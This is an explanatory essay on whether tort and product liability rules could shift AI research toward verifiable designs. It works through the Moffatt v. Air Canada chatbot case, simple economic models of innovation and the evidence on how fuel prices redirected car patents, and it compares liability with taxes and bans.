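# Can liability rules redirect research toward more verifiable AI designs?

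## What are liability rules, and what makes an AI design verifiable?

A liability rule determines who must pay compensation after a harm, and under what conditions. Most such rules belong to tort law, under which an injured person can sue whoever wrongly caused the injury, with or without a contract between them. Because these rules can make it expensive to cause harm, they also affect what firms choose to build. Economists and engineers have argued since the 1980s about how they affect research, and the debate now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). Some AI designs let a person check what the system has produced, while others require the person to trust it. If the makers or users of AI had to pay when it caused harm, research money might move toward designs whose output can be checked. It might also disappear, or go to firms and countries that the rule does not reach.

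*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how liability rules can apply to a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for the difference and did not get it. Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, chatbots included. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

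To avoid a repeat, a company in that position could add a line warning customers to check the policy page. It could add a filter that passes questions about refunds to a person. Such a filter would be an end-of-pipe fix, a safeguard added to an otherwise unchanged system. Or the company could rebuild the chatbot so that every answer comes from the current policy page and is displayed with the relevant passage. That would be an integrated change, which alters the core technology.

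A bill of C$812 would hardly justify the rebuild. The rebuild might be justified if thousands of customers receive the same wrong answer, or if the chatbot gives out drug doses rather than fares. The company cares about its expected liability cost, which Galasso and Luo (2019) write as H in *Punishing Robots*, a review of the economics of liability and innovation. H is what the firm expects an injury to cost it, counting the chance of a lawsuit, the damages, the legal fees and the lost reputation.

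### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Air Canada lost under a negligence rule, which makes the injurer pay only if it took less care than the law required. Negligence is the default rule for most risky activity in common-law countries. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that everyone owes a general duty of reasonable care to the people they foreseeably put at risk. Courts use precedent and expert opinion to decide what that duty requires, and they treat a breach of a safety statute or industry standard as strong evidence of carelessness.

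Strict liability makes the injurer pay however careful it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* contrasts dynamite blasting, where the duty is simply not to injure, with driving, where the duty is not to injure negligently. Under negligence, Air Canada might have won its case with records showing that staff had regularly tested the chatbot against the airline's policies, but those records would have made no difference under strict liability.

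Product liability, the law on harm from defective goods, mixes the two. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law guide US judges without binding them, endorsed strict liability for defective products that are unreasonably dangerous. Its 1998 restatement, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reproduces, sorts defects into three kinds:

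- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass.
- A design defect lies in the blueprint, so every unit has it. Under the 1998 text, a product has one when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.
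- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about such risks.

Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, while the tests for design and warning defects are closer to negligence. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted the 1998 design test in full, because it puts a heavy burden on the injured person. Most courts have juries weigh a design's risks against its usefulness.

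Whether a claim alleges a manufacturing defect or a design defect can decide the case. In *Ford v. Ledesma* (2007), excerpted in CALI's textbook, the owner of a nearly new pickup truck won $215,380 after its rear axle assembly came apart. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that a manufacturing defect means a deviation from Ford's own specifications. Without that instruction, the jury might have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and in Texas a design claim requires proof that a safer alternative existed.

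AI is hard to fit into these categories. Every copy of a given language model is the same, so a false answer, unlike the crack in the bottle, is rarely a flaw in one unit. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that the line between design and manufacturing does not fit AI neatly, and proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Whether AI is a product at all is also disputed. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that US courts had mostly declined to treat software outside a physical device as a product, while Sharkey argues that the scale of harm AI can cause is reason enough to treat it as one. Even if AI is a product, Moffatt could not have used the 1998 rules, because they cover harm to persons or property but not overpaying for a fare.

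Of the three kinds of defect, design defects matter most for research. A design claim compares the product's design with others the firm could have used, whereas a manufacturing claim takes the design as given. A new and safer design can therefore change what the law requires of everyone still selling the old one.

All of these rules compensate people who have suffered harm and deter others from causing it. Deterrence could redirect research, but it depends on victims suing. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (Rose-Ackerman, 1994) cites research finding that only one in ten injuries from medical malpractice leads to a lawsuit. If a firm's product did $1 million of harm, and victims sued at that rate and recovered exactly what they lost, the firm would pay $100,000 in damages. A redesign costing $300,000 that prevented this harm would be worth it to society but would lose the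 firm money, unless the firm also avoided enough legal fees and bad publicity to cover the difference.

### Acting after the harm or before it

Private people enforce liability by suing after a harm has happened, while a public authority enforces safety regulation beforehand. US drug law uses both. The Food and Drug Administration reviews trial data before a drug goes on sale, and patients can still sue over injuries discovered later. Sharkey values those suits partly for the information they reveal, since a drug's rarer side effects may appear only once a large and varied population is taking it.

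*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay in full for the harm they cause, how likely injurers are to escape suit, and how much each system costs to run. A firm whose assets and insurance are too small to cover the harm is judgment-proof, and the threat of owing more than it has does not change its behaviour. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither tool alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators know too little and injurers do not always pay for all the harm they cause, and that using both is generally better.

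Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that regulators writing rules in advance need some agreement on how large the risks of AI are, and that experts have none. Liability doesn't require that agreement because companies pay for the harm that actually occurs. It also lets the company choose how to reduce the risk, whether by changing the system's architecture, funding research into how models work inside, or testing more before release. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less confident in liability because a victim has to trace an injury back through a model to something its developer did. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank details, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

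### What makes a design verifiable

That tracing problem comes partly from how AI systems are designed. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing risk in the most advanced AI systems, argues that outsiders have an interest in knowing whether developers' safety claims are true, but that the opacity of AI development makes this difficult or impossible to find out. A verifiable design lets someone other than the system check its outputs or behaviour against sources, a specification or an inspectable record. Such designs fall into three broad families, which differ in the evidence available to the checker.

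Retrieval-grounded systems look up documents and link their answers to them. The rebuilt airline chatbot would be one, so a customer or a judge could read the passage behind an answer and see whether it supports the answer.

Formally verified systems come with a mathematical proof that they meet a written specification, for instance that a controller will never open two particular valves at once. The proof covers only the properties in the specification. A separate, much simpler program can check the proof line by line, so nobody needs to trust the system or the people who built it.

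The remaining family consists of systems built so that people can inspect, monitor or stop them. An AI agent that handles purchases might log every action in a form an auditor can read, and wait for a person's approval before it spends money. People check the system's behaviour over time rather than a single answer, and can stop it if they find a problem.

These families differ a good deal in cost and in the tasks they suit. They also differ in who does the checking, which matters because the developer that builds a model and the deployer that uses it are often separate firms. An airline can compare an answer with its own policy page, but it may be unable to inspect a model it rents from another firm.

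An answer can be verifiable and still be wrong. In Moffatt's case, the chatbot's answer linked the words "bereavement fares" to the page that contradicted it, so anyone who clicked could have found the error. The airline was still held liable. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another. Conversely, a chatbot that gives no links may be right every time, but its users have no way to tell.

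Verifiable also does not mean safe. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal radiation dose during brain scans. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* recounts that the Food and Drug Administration concluded the scanners' makers had not broken its rules, and that the machines would not have overexposed anyone if hospitals had used them as specified. The hospital had changed the settings. A proof that the scanner met its specification would have been sound, but it would not have protected those patients.

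Explainability also differs from verifiability. A language model can produce a fluent account of why it gave an answer, but unless the reader can test that account against something outside the model, they have to take it on trust, just like the answer. A formal proof can settle whether a system meets its specification, even though it may run to thousands of steps that explain nothing to a lay reader.

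### Direction, rate and location

A liability rule could affect research on verifiable designs in three ways. It could change the direction of research (which designs people work on), its rate (how much work they do in total) or its location (which firms do it, and in which countries). Suppose an industry spends $100 million a year on AI research, $20 million of it on verifiable designs. If a new rule raises the $20 million to $40 million and the total stays the same, only the direction has changed. If both figures fall by a fifth, only the rate has changed. If half the work moves abroad and nothing else changes, only the location has changed.

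In practice, a liability rule would probably change both total research funding and the share that goes to verifiable designs. If the total drops to $50 million and $15 million of it goes to verifiable designs, their share rises from 20 to 30 percent, but they receive less funding than before. Evidence about shares alone therefore cannot show whether a rule has produced more verifiable AI.

*Overview and Perspectives* (Jones and Hunziker, 1994), the introduction to a National Academy of Engineering volume on liability, reports the lawyer Victor Schwartz's point that foreign firms face US rules whenever they sell in the United States. A firm that moves its research abroad but keeps its American customers therefore gains less than it might seem to, although injured people find it harder to collect from a foreign company.

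Michael Porter, a Harvard scholar of business competition, gave the best-known statement of the pessimistic view. In a 1990 book he concluded that in the United States "product liability is so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation", and Galasso and Luo report that he recommended a systematic overhaul. Engineers in the National Academy volume describe how liability might slow innovation. One reported that general aviation staff in some cases spent 20 percent of their time on documents for lawsuits. Car engineers felt constrained even in discussing safety improvements, because a plaintiff's lawyer could present any change as an admission that the old design was deficient. If that fear is widespread, liability holds back the redesigns it is supposed to encourage. Hyperdimensional's 2025 essay *How Should AI Liability Work?* applies the complaint to AI and adds that new products are hard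 to insure because they have no accident record on which to base a premium.

In *The Competitive Advantage of Nations*, an article with the same title as his book, Porter (1990) urged governments to enforce strict product and safety standards, arguing that they push companies to improve quality and upgrade their technology. He wanted the process around these standards to be quick and streamlined. So he seems to have objected to liability more because it was extreme and unpredictable than because it made firms answer for unsafe goods.

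Liability may also encourage innovation, because a firm that must pay for injuries has a reason to invent products that cause fewer of them. Galasso and Luo point out that liability discourages new technology that is riskier than what it replaces and encourages new technology that is safer, so a general chilling effect describes only part of its influence. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993), a study of US manufacturers, provides some early support for both views. Higher liability costs were associated with more product innovation when those costs were low or moderate, and with less when they were very high.

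Galasso and Luo's Brookings essay names three conditions under which they would expect liability to discourage innovation more than it encourages it: exceptionally high damages, unpredictable court outcomes, and safer technology that is unavailable or too expensive. The last condition depends on engineering as much as on law. A developer with no affordable verifiable design can respond to higher liability costs only by paying them, adding end-of-pipe fixes or selling less.

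## How could liability change what researchers work on?

Whether higher liability costs lead a firm to redesign its product depends largely on how the new design compares with the one it already sells. Galasso and Luo compare the two in a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### A firm with an old design and a new one

The model describes a technology with two numbers, each between 0 and 1. One is b, the profit before liability that the firm expects from a product that uses the technology. The other is r, the probability that the product injures someone. An injury costs the firm H on average, so its expected profit is b − rH.

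The firm already sells a product based on an old technology, O, and can try to develop a new one, N. It chooses a research effort, x, which equals the probability that the research succeeds. Effort costs x²/2, so each equal increase in effort costs more than the last. Raising x from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.005, and raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 costs another 0.015.

If the research succeeds, the firm sells N. If it fails, the firm goes on selling O. Its expected payoff is

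x(bN − rN·H) + (1 − x)(bO − rO·H) − x²/2

A small increase in x gives the firm a slightly better chance of earning N's profit instead of O's. The benefit is the gap between the two profits, and the cost is the slope of x²/2, which is simply x. The firm does best by raising x until it equals the gap:

x = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)H

If the right-hand side is negative, the firm puts no effort into N (x is zero). Otherwise, effort depends on N's commercial advantage (bN − bO) and its safety advantage (rO − rN), which matters more as H rises. Insurance doesn't remove this effect, because even a fully insured firm loses staff time and reputation when someone sues it, so H stays above zero.

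### A worked example

Suppose an AI company sells an opaque system with b = 0.50 and r = 0.10. One team could develop a verifiable design that earns slightly less (b = 0.45) but is much safer (r = 0.02). Another team could develop a stronger opaque system with b = 0.70 and r = 0.15. The teams work independently, and each compares its project with the current system. If one unit is $100 million, the current system earns $50 million before liability, and an injury costs the company $100 million when H = 1.

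Effort on the verifiable design is then −0.05 + 0.08H, and effort on the stronger opaque design is 0.20 − 0.05H.

| H | Effort on verifiable design | Effort on stronger opaque design | Total research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | $2.0 million |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.15 | $1.2 million |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | $1.1 million |

Research on the verifiable design starts only when H exceeds 0.625, where the design's safety advantage makes up for its lower profit. Below that point, liability slows research without redirecting it. For example, raising H from 0 to 0.6 would cut effort on the opaque design from 0.20 to 0.17 and produce no research on the verifiable one. Above 0.625, effort on the verifiable design grows while effort on the opaque one shrinks, and the two are equal near H = 1.92.

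Total spending nearly halves between H = 0 and H = 2, while the verifiable project's share rises from zero to 55 percent. By H = 3, spending is back to $1.9 million, almost all of it on the verifiable design. In this example, raising liability moderately mostly slows research, while raising it further mostly redirects research toward the verifiable design.

The manufacturers that Viscusi and Moore studied showed the opposite order, innovating more at first and less once liability costs were very high. The model can produce the initial increase if the verifiable design earns as much as the current system, because research on it would then begin with the first dollar of liability. Manufacturers in the 1980s may well have had cheap safety improvements available. The later decline is harder to produce because firms in the model cannot give up and leave the market.

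Liability also has less effect on research when the commercial gap between designs is large. Galasso and Luo note that small changes in liability matter most for technologies that promise only a modest gain in profit. If the stronger opaque system had b = 0.90 instead of 0.70, effort on it would still be 0.30 at H = 2, and the verifiable design would not receive equal effort until H reached about 3.5.

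Liability redirects research only if the verifiable design lowers r. If that design injured people as often as the current system, rO − rN would be zero, the formula would give −0.05 at every level of H, and the company would never develop the design. If r fell only from 0.10 to 0.09, research would start at H = 5. A link to the source, like the one in Moffatt's case, does not lower r if no customer clicks on it.

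### What the simple model leaves out

The model gives every design the same H, but a verifiable design could change H as well as r. Galasso and Luo suggest that makers of AI products may want to build in data recording, because shared evidence helps the two sides settle lawsuits sooner. The same records could also help victims win. In the example at H = 1, the company would drop the verifiable project if an injury caused by the new design cost it 2.5 times as much as one caused by the current system.

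The firm that pays for the injury may not be the one that does the research. Suppose hospitals bear the cost when an AI system recommends a wrong dose. The developer then has no H of its own, but hospitals will pay more for a system that is less likely to get them sued, which raises b for the safer design. This requires buyers who can tell which system is safer. Galasso and Luo look for this kind of effect in their studies of medical devices, where liability for doctors may change what device makers invent.

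A developer also has to keep enough of the reward. If rivals can copy a safety feature, the inventor cannot charge extra for it, and b falls. But Galasso and Luo note that a large firm may still gain from developing safety features and giving them to its competitors when customers cannot tell safe products from unsafe ones, because one firm's accident can then frighten customers away from the whole industry.

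Finally, the two teams in the example do not compete for money or customers, though in a real company they probably would. The economist Joshua Gans has studied a problem closer to that situation, using a model of two architectures.

### Why research tends to stay on its path

The firm in Galasso and Luo's model makes a single decision, but real research builds on earlier research. A choice made today therefore changes which projects are worth pursuing later. Directed technical change is the economic theory of how prices, market size and policy determine which technologies people research. Susskind (2025), in *Directed technological change*, traces the idea to the early twentieth century and says economists then largely ignored it until recently.

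*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two forces that steer research. The price effect draws research toward scarce inputs, because they sell at higher prices. The market-size effect draws it toward abundant inputs, because an invention earns more when more people can use it. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how readily buyers replace one thing with another. Acemoglu applied the framework to wages, offering an explanation of why new technology favoured unskilled workers around 1800 and skilled workers in the late twentieth century.

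A liability rule would affect research mainly by changing the size of the market for verifiable systems. If it made opaque systems more expensive, some buyers would switch to verifiable ones, and more customers would then be paying for research on verifiable designs.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, added accumulated knowledge. In their model, an economy produces its output from clean and dirty inputs, and each scientist chooses which of the two to work on. A scientist who succeeds improves a machine by a fixed percentage and gets a patent for one period. The expected reward for clean research, divided by the reward for dirty research, is

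(ηc/ηd) × (pc/pd)^(1/(1−α)) × (Lc/Ld) × (Ac/Ad)

Here η is the chance that research succeeds, p the price of the input, L the number of workers who produce it, and A the quality of the technology so far. The constant α reflects how much production relies on machines rather than labour. The price ratio is Acemoglu's price effect, and the ratio of workers is the market-size effect. The ratio of A's is there because a 10 percent improvement to a good machine is worth more than one to a poor machine.

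Prices and employment themselves depend on how advanced each technology is. After allowing for that, and leaving aside a small correction for progress in the current period, the formula shrinks to

(ηc/ηd) × (Ac/Ad)^((1−α)(ε−1))

where ε is the elasticity of substitution. Take α = 1/3, equal chances of success, and a clean technology half as advanced as the dirty one. With ε = 3, clean research pays about 40 percent as much as dirty research. With ε = 10, it pays less than 2 percent as much, because hardly anyone buys the worse of two products that do the same job.

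A technology that starts behind therefore attracts little research and falls further behind, which economists call path dependence. But whenever ε is above 1, a subsidy that lasts until clean technology has caught up enough will move all research to it, and path dependence will keep it there after the subsidy ends.

Moving research to clean technology does not always end the pollution. Dirty production stops growing in the long run only if ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 when α = 1/3. In that case a temporary policy can be enough, if the environment is in good enough condition to survive the transition. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, scientists move to clean technology but the growing economy still uses more and more of the dirty input, so the policy has to be permanent. If ε is below 1, the two inputs are complements, meaning they are needed together, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting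 effect on where scientists work.

How well a verifiable AI design can substitute for an opaque one depends on the task. A retrieval-grounded chatbot can replace an opaque one for questions about air fares, but a formally verified valve controller is no substitute for a language model that drafts contracts. Tools for monitoring AI agents are closer to complements, since they are useful only alongside agents. In the model, research on complements favours whichever technology is behind, so progress in agents might draw research into monitoring even without a liability rule. Temporary liability would be most effective where two designs compete for the same customers, as the two chatbots do.

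Delaying redirection prolongs the slow growth that follows it, because the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this slowdown as the number of periods the economy needs after the switch to reach the output it would have reached in one period without the switch. With ε = 3, α = 1/3 and 10 percent progress per period, their formula gives three periods if clean technology starts half as advanced as dirty technology, and five if it starts a quarter as advanced.

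They also find that the best policy pairs a pollution tax with a subsidy for clean research, because a tax high enough to both cut pollution and redirect research would distort the economy too much. Like the tax, liability charges for harm and influences research indirectly. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2009) were fairly optimistic that one country could act alone. In their two-region model, environmental regulation in the North alone may be enough to avoid a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes.

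### Fuel prices and car patents

The best test of whether a change in costs redirects research comes from the car industry. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) counts inventions patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, which screens out most minor ones. It classes patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. Its main analysis follows 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

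Oil costs roughly the same everywhere, so the study relied on differences in fuel tax between countries and on how much each country mattered to each firm. For a firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, the study averaged the two countries' fuel prices, giving the American price two-thirds of the weight and the German price one-third, with a further adjustment for the size of each economy. The weights used only patents filed before 1986, so a firm's later research could not affect them.

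A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones a year later. In an average year, a thousand of these patent holders filed 81 clean patents and 227 dirty ones, so a 10 percent price rise would have meant roughly 8 more clean patents and 13 fewer dirty ones. That would have raised the clean share from 26 to 29 percent and slightly lowered the total. The direction of patenting therefore changed more clearly than the total. By 2005 firms were filing 60 percent as many clean patents as dirty ones, and at that ratio the gain in clean patents would roughly equal the loss in dirty ones.

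Some of the dirty patents covered ways to make combustion engines burn less fuel. When Aghion and colleagues analyzed these "grey" patents separately, they estimated that higher fuel prices increased them slightly, but they could not distinguish the effect from zero. In theory, the effect could go either way, because expensive fuel makes efficiency more valuable but also shrinks the market for combustion cars. The nearest counterpart in AI is a safeguard that makes an opaque system less harmful and so keeps it on sale. The estimate is too imprecise to settle whether higher costs lead to more safeguards of that kind.

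The data also show path dependence. A firm with 10 percent more past dirty patents filed about 5.6 percent more dirty patents and only 1.4 percent more clean ones. A firm also filed 2.7 percent more clean patents when other firms had done 10 percent more clean research where its inventors lived. In a simulation with fuel prices frozen at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean car patents overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. With a permanent 40 percent price rise, it did so in 2020.

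General concern about the climate probably doesn't explain the results. Such concern would be expected to raise both electricity and fuel prices, yet higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents. Fuel taxes alone gave a similar pattern, with smaller effects. The evidence for an increase in clean patents is weaker than the evidence for a fall in dirty ones. One alternative statistical method put the increase at 7 percent rather than 10, and another found a small increase that could have been due to chance. Neither method found an increase when the sample started in 1991.

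Dechezleprêtre and Hémous's (2022) review of the field, *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, also finds ample evidence that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices. The size of the response is less certain. Aghion and colleagues compare their 2016 result with those of two other studies. Earlier work by David Popp found that a 10 percent rise in energy prices increased the share of energy-saving patents by only 0.6 percent, while a study of US cars found 4 percent. Both studies counted efficiency improvements as clean. On that broader definition, the carmakers' response in the 2016 study was between 4 and 6 percent.

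### From fuel prices to lawsuits

Liability rules, like fuel prices, make a harmful technology more expensive and leave the firm to find an alternative. But a carmaker can look up the price of fuel, and last year's price is a good guide to next year's. An AI developer has to estimate H from a small number of lawsuits, many of them about other products. It therefore responds to the liability it perceives, which is why Brookings' essay on scanners and implants discusses risk perception and tort law together.

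Companies may also pay for liability years later. One supplier of material for medical implants took ten years to win every lawsuit against it. In the invented AI example, H = 1.5 is far above the threshold of 0.625. But if the company expected to pay after ten years and discounted future costs at 10 percent a year, that H would count as only 0.58 today, and the company would not start the verifiable project. A judgment-proof firm may never reach the threshold. If it has $50 million in assets and insurance, it cannot lose more than the equivalent of H = 0.5, however much a court awards.

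The benefit of switching is also less certain with AI than with cars. Every petrol car needs petrol, and a fully electric car avoids that expense. But an opaque AI system may run for years without leading to a lawsuit, and a verifiable one can still cause an injury that leads to one. The fuel-price study is therefore good evidence that firms redirect research when a cost is large, visible and avoidable, but much weaker evidence of how they respond to a cost they can barely estimate.

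Customers' values, as well as costs, may influence what researchers work on. In a later study of 8,562 car-industry firms, Aghion and co-authors found that exposure to customers with stronger environmental values made clean innovation more likely, especially where competition was intense. Realistic increases in both environmental values and competition could have as much effect as a major rise in fuel prices. If hospitals or banks insisted on AI they could check, developers might similarly shift their research toward verifiable designs, even without a change in the law.

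A review published by the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Acemoglu's framework misunderstands how discovery works because it assumes that research goes into one of two known kinds of goods. The review adds that even if the direction of research was not inevitable, it may not be something anyone can design. The objection has some force for AI because verifiable and opaque designs overlap. A retrieval-grounded system usually contains the same sort of language model as an opaque chatbot, so improving the model helps both.

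That overlap weakens path dependence but does not necessarily refute the theory. Acemoglu and colleagues note that their main results still hold with limited spillover between clean and dirty research, and the carmakers' experience with combustion engines did help them a little with clean patents. Sorting AI research is also feasible. Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, classified AI patent applications from 57 countries by how much data the technology needs, to study how privacy law shaped the direction of AI. A similar test of liability would need to classify designs by how easily an outsider can check them, which is harder to determine from a patent.

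Some economists doubt that governments should try to direct innovation. *Markets and new industrial policy* (2025) favours a "largely directionless environment" in which markets and states interact at many scales. This criticism applies less to liability than to a subsidy for a chosen architecture, because liability leaves the choice of design to the firm. Courts still have to judge particular technologies when they compare a product with a safer alternative design, but only after someone has been hurt.

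Susskind groups the limitations of directed technological change into technical, political and moral ones, so even a policy that works may be the wrong one. In *Steering Technological Progress*, a paper on AI and jobs, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) ask when society should steer innovation toward technology that raises demand for workers. They find that steering is worth more where social safety nets are less efficient. As technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering grow up to a critical point and then decline, and the best policy shifts toward redistributing income. Their model concerns wages, but part of the reasoning also applies to injuries, because preventing an injury through a better design is worth more when the victim would receive little compensation afterwards.

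## Does liability steer research better than taxes, bans or subsidies?

Instead of relying on lawsuits, a government that wants safer designs could ban a harmful technology, tax it, require approval before sale or pay for research into an alternative. Which works best depends largely on how much anyone knows about the harm when the government has to decide. Some harms from AI are discovered only after a system is in wide use.

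### Two designs and one pool of scientists

Nuclear power shows what can happen when one design gets ahead early. Heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But the light-water design was used in nuclear submarines, private companies then adopted it, and the other designs fell behind. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) uses this history to introduce a model in which two architectures, A and B, compete for a fixed pool of scientists.

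A suits some industries better and B suits others. The model has two periods, and in each one scientists choose a design to work on. If the work succeeds, the design's quality rises by one step, and industries then decide which design to adopt. Either design may be harmful, but only use can reveal it. If every industry uses A for a period and nothing goes wrong, A is safe. If the two designs split the market evenly and B shows no harm, a 50 percent chance that B is harmful falls to one in three.

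Suppose design A has advanced one step after the first period and design B has not. Most scientists then choose A because it pays at least twice as well, even if nobody suspects either design of causing harm. If a quality step is worth 100, A's scientists earn 50 from a further step when B stalls and 42 when B succeeds. B's scientists earn 25 from a first step when A stalls and 17 when A succeeds.

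Some of this crowding is useful, because an improvement to the leading design benefits more industries. But the market tends to produce too much of it, because scientists working on the same design share the reward equally. If 80 scientists give A an 80 percent chance of success and one more would raise it to 80.1 percent, the newcomer adds almost nothing but still collects an equal share, mostly taken from the other 80. The same person might have made much more difference to B. Gans takes this effect from a 2021 paper by Hopenhayn and Squintani. It depends on how quickly the benefit of adding scientists falls, and it disappears for one common mathematical form of that relationship.

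### Why it can pay to improve the harmful design

Moving scientists to B might look like sensible insurance in case A proves harmful. Gans finds that it sometimes isn't.

In this example, a quality step is still worth 100 to an industry that the design suits perfectly, and a harmful design does 150 in harm. Use has now shown that A is harmful. After one step, A does more harm than good, but after two it is worth 200 − 150 = 50. A first step on B is worth 100 minus the expected harm, which comes to 25 if B has an even chance of being harmful. Improving A is then the better choice, and the best policy puts more than half of the scientists on it. If B had only a 20 percent chance of being harmful, a first step on it would be worth 70, and most scientists should work on B. The two options are worth the same when B has a one in three chance of being harmful.

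In general, A should get more scientists when

µ > (δ − Δ)/δ

where µ is the chance that B is harmful, δ the harm and Δ the value of a quality step. At even odds, this holds for any harm smaller than two quality steps, which is the upper limit in Gans's main model.

If A is an opaque language model and B is a verifiable design that few people have used, a good policy could therefore send more research to the opaque model. It would favor the verifiable design only if people had reason to think that design safer before using it. A proof or a record of inspections might give them that reason.

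The argument also requires harm to stay constant as A improves. That is plausible for a chatbot that misquotes air fares, since a wrong fare costs the customer the same however capable the chatbot is. It is less plausible for a system that criminals can misuse, because a more capable system may do more damage. In Gans's example of this case, harm is always 1.5 times quality, so improving A only increases the net damage. And if the harm is fixed but larger than two quality steps, no achievable advance can offset it, which strengthens the case for a ban.

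### How Gans ranks the four instruments

Gans compares a ban on research, a ban on adoption, a tax on adoption, and liability for actual harm. He assumes that the regulator can ban or tax a design only when there is evidence that it is harmful, because acting on suspicion would be politically difficult. He also assumes that nobody can be liable for more than the surplus the technology created. He sets this limit using the combined surplus of the design's users and makers, but notes that a real court might hold only one of them liable, which would lower the limit.

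Suppose again that regulators know A is harmful and are unsure about B. A research ban does worst because it sends all the scientists to B but leaves industries free to keep using A in its present, harmful form. An adoption ban also sends all the scientists to B, but it stops the use of A too. A tax equal to A's harm does at least as well as the adoption ban. Nobody will pay 150 to use a design worth 100, so industries stop using the present version, but scientists still have a reason to work on a version worth 200.

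The tax is flawed because it applies only to A. If half of all industries have used B without incident, B has a one in three chance of being harmful and an expected harm of 50. Nobody pays for that expected harm, because the regulator has no proof that B is harmful. B then looks better than it is, and A gets too few users and too few scientists. Gans finds that taxing A at less than its full harm would help, and that the best tax on A is sometimes zero.

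Liability deals with this problem because B's users know they will have to pay if B turns out to be harmful, so they count the possible payment as a cost when they choose. In the running example, the share of industries using A would be as follows.

| | Both designs reach two steps | Only A reaches two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on A's known harm | 20% | 33% |
| Liability | 25% | 43% |
| Best outcome for society | 25% | 50% |

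Liability gives the best split when both designs advance. When only A does, B is worth 100 and its users can never owe more than that, even though the harm would be 150. They count an expected cost of 33 instead of 50, so too many of them stay with B. (The summary table in the January 2025 working paper adds B's expected penalty where this calculation subtracts it. The 43 percent would then be 27, and liability would do worse than the tax, contrary to Gans's own argument.)

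The only tax that liability outperforms is one limited to proven harm. Gans also shows that a tax on the expected harm of both designs, proven or not, would produce the best outcome, provided that scientists do not overcrowd the leading design for the reason described above. Liability's advantage is that the government does not have to estimate B's harm in advance. Weil makes a similar argument about AI risks on which experts disagree.

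The result also assumes that harm is always discovered and compensated. If victims sued as rarely as they do over medical malpractice, about one time in ten, B's users would face an expected cost of 5, and A's users would face 15 instead of 150. Industries would keep using A even at one step, which the tax would have prevented. Gans calls liability a relatively optimistic assumption in practice, and says this is one reason bans are easier to impose.

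### When it is better to wait

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a different assumption about learning. Their model has a safe old technology and a new one that improves faster but might lead to a disaster. Society learns about the danger as time passes, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the new technology. Early adoption therefore doesn't speed up learning, but it exposes more sectors if the disaster comes, and some of them will be unable to switch back.

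Their numerical example starts with a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster happens after 20 years on average, does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and leaves half of the sectors using the technology unable to abandon it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to about 8 percent. The best plan is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Adoption reaches every sector after about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and after almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Slower adoption is better when the technology improves faster, partly because the damage grows along with its capabilities. Faster progress also puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little.

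When firms bear only part of the damage, they adopt a new technology too early, and sectors sometimes adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector would correct both problems. A single tax rate can delay adoption but cannot change the order, so it is enough only if the sectors that would harm society most are also those where firms themselves would lose most. Where the order is wrong, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and barring the others until a set date. A temporary ban on adoption can therefore be a useful addition to a tax in their analysis, although it never beats a tax in Gans's ranking.

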